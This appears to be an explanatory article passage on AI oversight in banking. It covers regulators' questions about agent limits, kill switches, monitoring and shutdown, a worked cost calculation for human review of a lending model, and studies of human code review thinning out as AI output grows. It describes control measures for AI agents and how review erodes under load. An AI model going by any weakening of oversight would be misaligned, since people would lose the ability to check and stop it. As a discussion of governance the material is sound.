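### What American regulators asked banks

Bank regulators were asking about the same measures in June 2026, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. The OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They asked whether banks had kill switches and who had the authority to use them. They also asked whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, how banks checked their vendors' subcontractors, and whether a bank could leave a vendor after a security breach.

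By October regulators were asking more about agents, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was asking too, according to another Reuters report, published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Examiners asked what limits banks put on agents, how they monitored and approved agents' actions, whether they could trace and audit those actions, and how they would shut an agent down. They also asked whether banks used Chinese-developed models. Both reports rely on unnamed people, who said the regulators were still only gathering information.

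Euro area supervisors went a little further and asked banks to make sure they could switch AI systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some banks still had significant gaps.

A bank can have all these controls and still be slow to use them if nobody knows whose job it is. A good test, suggested in an opinion article in American Banker, is whether the bank could name the person responsible for each AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first.

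### What the controls cost

Human review is usually the main expense, because a second model call costs far less than an officer's time. Suppose the lender's model recommends approval or refusal on 10,000 applications and is wrong on 10% of them. A second model has the same error rate, and the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.5. Officers take 30 minutes per file, correct half of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct recommendations.

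| | Files read | Officer hours | Errors removed, after subtracting new ones | Hours per error removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers read only the disagreements | 900 | 450 | about 220 | 2 |
| Officers read every file | 10,000 | 5,000 | 410 | 12 |

Reading the other 9,100 files takes 4,550 hours and removes about 190 more errors. That is about 24 hours per error, or $1,440 at $60 an hour. A wrong decision on an $80,000 loan probably costs the lender or the applicant more than that, so officers should read every file. For a store card with a $300 limit, it makes more sense to read only the files on which the models disagree and a random sample of the rest. The calculation optimistically assumes that officers are as careful when the models agree as when they disagree.

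It also assumes that the lender has enough officers. Software companies have already seen AI produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The number of proposed code changes, each of which must be submitted for review, grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

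Much of the checking moved to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

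Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily help human reviewers keep up. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational. Of those who compared the present with the time before AI wrote code, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Most said that AI had made their reviews better and faster, yet those who used it for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI. One developer said that colleagues waiting for a review want their code approved rather than reviewed.

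He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. At the lender, three officers who each spend six hours a day on files can read 36 files a day between them. If the model produces 90 recommendations a day that need an officer, the lender can hire more officers, accept fewer applications or let a queue build up. If it does none of these, the officers will probably keep up by reading less of each file.

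### Do heavy controls protect people or only slow useful systems?

Some software companies have concluded that human review is now the obstacle. One of them, StrongDM, tells its agents that people must not review the code, according to Newman and colleagues. This view gets some support from the company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a smaller share of the code but the share of changes that developers later had to reverse didn't rise.

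Using too little AI can also be a risk. In December 2025 the OCC warned that a lack of investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance" (RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025)). A sound business also loses if it waits six weeks for a loan it could have had in two days.

Heavy controls can make a company less safe if staff avoid them. An employee who needs three signatures to summarise a document with the approved tool may paste a customer's bank statements into a free chatbot on a personal phone. None of the four controls applies to that chatbot, and the company has no record of its use. It is hard to know how common this is because employees have good reason to hide it.

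The security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project require human review of every code change, both for security and so that someone is responsible. Researchers who counted reversals warn that this measure misses defects, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, so their study rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not gradual damage. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed had noticed more small faults and constant patches.

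The evidence from software is weakest for high-stakes decisions. A developer can often reverse a bad code change in minutes, but the bakery's owner can't easily recover a shop that went to another tenant while the lender reconsidered. The case for light review is therefore good for drafts and reversible actions, but poor for refusing loans, denying treatment or sending large payments.

A lender can act on both arguments. In the low tier, it can give staff a good approved tool that needs no signatures, so they have little reason to use an unapproved one. In the upper tiers, it can measure how many errors each control catches. If a manager's second signature on refusals catches none of 50 planted errors, the lender should drop it and give the first officer more time with the file.
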